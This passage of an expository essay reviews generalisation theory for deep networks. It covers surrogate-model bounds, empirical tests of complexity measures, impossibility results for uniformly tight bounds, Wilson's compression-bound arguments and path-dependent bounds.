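Forgetting less than 4% of each example turns a vacuous bound into a tight one. But forgetting everything would make the argument empty, because the surrogate would be the same for every training set. Its own gap would average zero, and all of the original gap would reappear as a difference in training error. Negrea and colleagues warn about such tautologies.

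They also study linear regression with more weights than examples and noisy labels. The surrogate is the model that the same procedure would learn from noiseless labels. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence controls the surrogate's gap. But the difference in training error between the two models approaches the variance of the noise, because the original model fits the noise and the surrogate doesn't.

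Both examples require knowing the data distribution, which nobody knows for photographs or text. *Bound to Disagree* avoids this requirement by measuring the disagreement between a network and its surrogate on unlabelled examples. This gives a certificate for the original network but does not explain why the two networks agree.

### Do the measures track test error?

If networks generalise because their norms are small, then networks with smaller norms should generalise better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested such predictions on over 10,000 convolutional networks, trained with systematic changes to common settings. For these networks it computed more than 40 complexity measures, taken from theory and earlier experiments. Changing the settings systematically matters because a measure and the test error might move together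 only because both depend on, say, the network's depth. Some measures predicted generalisation well, but several norm-based ones tended to rise as the test error fell.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects to judging measures by their average success. A measure that ranks networks correctly in nine kinds of comparison and always wrongly in a tenth has a good average, but it can't be the general reason why networks generalise. The paper tests 24 measures, derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, in 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental environment. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments.

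In 2025 Zhang and Louis argued that many measures are also fragile, meaning that small changes to training can alter them substantially while barely affecting the network's performance.

A bound can be correct and still rank networks in the wrong order. If one network has an error of 5% and a bound of 80%, and another has an error of 10% and a bound of 60%, both bounds hold, but the network with the lower error has the higher bound. A wrong ranking like this counts against the idea that the quantity in the bound makes the networks generalise.

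### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that some of this failure is unavoidable. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Their first result concerns bounds that depend only on the training set, the learned model and the class of models it was chosen from.

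Suppose a class can produce every possible labelling of d points, the true labelling is one of these chosen at random, and a training set contains n examples from these points, with n at most d/2. One algorithm ignores the data and returns a fixed classifier that happens to be perfect. Another fits the training examples and guesses the remaining labels, so it gets about half of the unseen points wrong and has a risk of at least about (d − n)/(2d). Both return a classifier with no training errors, and it is impossible to tell from the training set and the classifier which algorithm was used. Any single estimate must therefore be off by about (d − n)/(4d) in one of the two cases, which is 12.5 percentage points when n = d/2. This failure affects roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the theorem.

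Gastpar and colleagues argue that this covers many norm-based bounds and some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. It does not cover test-set bounds, because they use additional data.

Knowing the algorithm may not be enough to tell from the training data whether a learned rule generalises. For example, a parity function checks whether a particular subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one is either perfect or wrong half the time. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions usually fit the data. An algorithm can favour one family of them and learn those well, but data from a function outside the family will often fit a member of the family too. The algorithm then returns a function with an error of 50%, and the training data can't be used to distinguish this failure from a success.

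Gastpar and colleagues show that, for algorithms with this kind of preference, every estimator of the risk is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14% for some true rule. In a version with 11 classes, the error is at least 45 points with a probability of at least 40%, so the estimator does little better than a coin toss between the two possible error rates. More generally, if an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well enough, no bound for it can be tight for all distributions.

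How much this matters for real networks depends on whether a bound needs to be tight for all distributions. Gastpar and colleagues apply their first theorem to a set of natural images, but the theorem allows arbitrary labels, and real labels are not arbitrary. They acknowledge that uniform tightness may be the wrong goal and that one can often check whether a bound is tight in a particular case. They think anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

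### Wilson's case for compression bounds

A compression bound makes such a choice through its code. The bound is valid for any distribution, but it can be small only if the rules that occur in practice have short descriptions in that code. Wilson builds on this to argue that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already explain behaviour that many researchers consider mysterious.

One such puzzle is *benign overfitting*, in which a model that can fit pure noise still generalises on real data. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial of order 150. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty

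Σ γ^j·w_j², summed over all orders j, with γ greater than 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of order j. If γ is 2, a coefficient of order 10 costs 1,024 times as much as a constant of the same size. Points on a straight line produce a straight line, because higher orders would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Random points make the model use the high orders and fit the noise. The class is equally large in both cases, which is why Rademacher complexity cannot tell them apart, but the solution is much simpler in the first. Wilson calls a preference of this kind a *soft inductive bias*, because it discourages complex solutions without excluding them.

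A Gaussian process, a classical method that can have infinitely many parameters, also reproduces a well-known neural network result on CIFAR-10. It fits every training label, and its test error rises steadily as more labels are randomised. Its marginal likelihood, which corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, falls as the test error rises.

Wilson makes a similar argument about size. In *double descent*, test error falls as a model grows, rises around the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Wilson attributes the second fall to simpler solutions and measures simplicity by the *effective dimensionality*

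Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α),

where the λ_i are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a fixed constant. A direction with a curvature of 100α counts as 0.99 and one with a curvature of α/100 as 0.01, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data pin down. For both an image classifier and a linear model, it rose until the model could fit the data and then fell along with the test error.

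This is a good answer to the claim that large networks contradict learning theory, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation of why they generalise. The 16.6% error bound on CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as evidence that compression bounds can be surprisingly tight, was in effect a test on held-out data. Without pretraining, the bound was 58.2%.

Wilson also writes that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, but this depends on the storage method. The quantised files of the LLaMA2 models grew with model size, whereas requential coding gave larger models shorter codes at a given loss.

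Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows another limit of compression bounds. The classifier that gradient descent returns has noise weights, which encode random details of the training set and have no short description. A compression bound is therefore vacuous for this classifier, although it is tight once the noise weights are removed.

Wilson's account also assumes that neural networks and real data both tend toward low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Wilson cites evidence for this, and if it's true, we should expect networks to fit real data with compressible functions. But the bounds don't establish this tendency, and Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why it seems to grow with model size.

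### Bounds over the path of training

Another group of bounds tries to bring the training process into the theorem. A training run visits only a thin path through the space of possible weights, and this path depends on the data. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have roughly the form

largest gap on the path ≲ √( (complexity of the path + information term + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

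The information term measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. It loosens the bound because the set of networks that the guarantee covers depends on the data. But each training set needs a guarantee only for its own path, so the theorem no longer has to hold for a classifier learned from one dataset and evaluated on its reversed twin.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) extended PAC-Bayes from single networks to sets of networks in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*. The prior and posterior become distributions over whole sets, and the information term is the KL divergence between them. Dupuis and colleagues used this to prove bounds that hold along the entire path of Langevin dynamics.

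Later work describes the shape of the path in more detail. To calculate one measure, the *lifetime sum*, researchers join all the visited weight settings by the shortest possible tree of straight lines, raise the length of each line to a power α, and add up the results. With α = 1, a thousand settings spaced 0.001 apart give a sum of about 1, and a thousand spaced 0.1 apart give about 100. A run that settles into a small region therefore has low complexity, which fits the idea that implicit bias confines training to a simple part of the space.

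The information term is the obstacle. Leroux and colleagues explain that one can control it analytically for continuous Langevin dynamics, but that no usable limit exists for SGD or Adam, the optimisers people actually use. Recent work by Tuci and colleagues replaces it with *stability*, a limit β on how much the loss along the path can change for each training example that someone replaces. For a loss between 0 and 1 and α = 1, the largest gap on the path is then, on average, at most about

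β^(1/3) · ( 4 + 2√(2·ln(1 + 4L√n·E)) ),

where E is the lifetime sum and L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Unlike most of the other bounds, this one holds only on average over training sets.

With 60,000 examples, L = 1, E = 10 and β = 1/60,000, the limit is 0.32. Making the path ten times longer raises it only to 0.35. If β is 0.001 instead, the limit rises to about 1.26 and the bound is vacuous. The shape of the path therefore matters far less here than the stability of the optimiser, which the theorem assumes.
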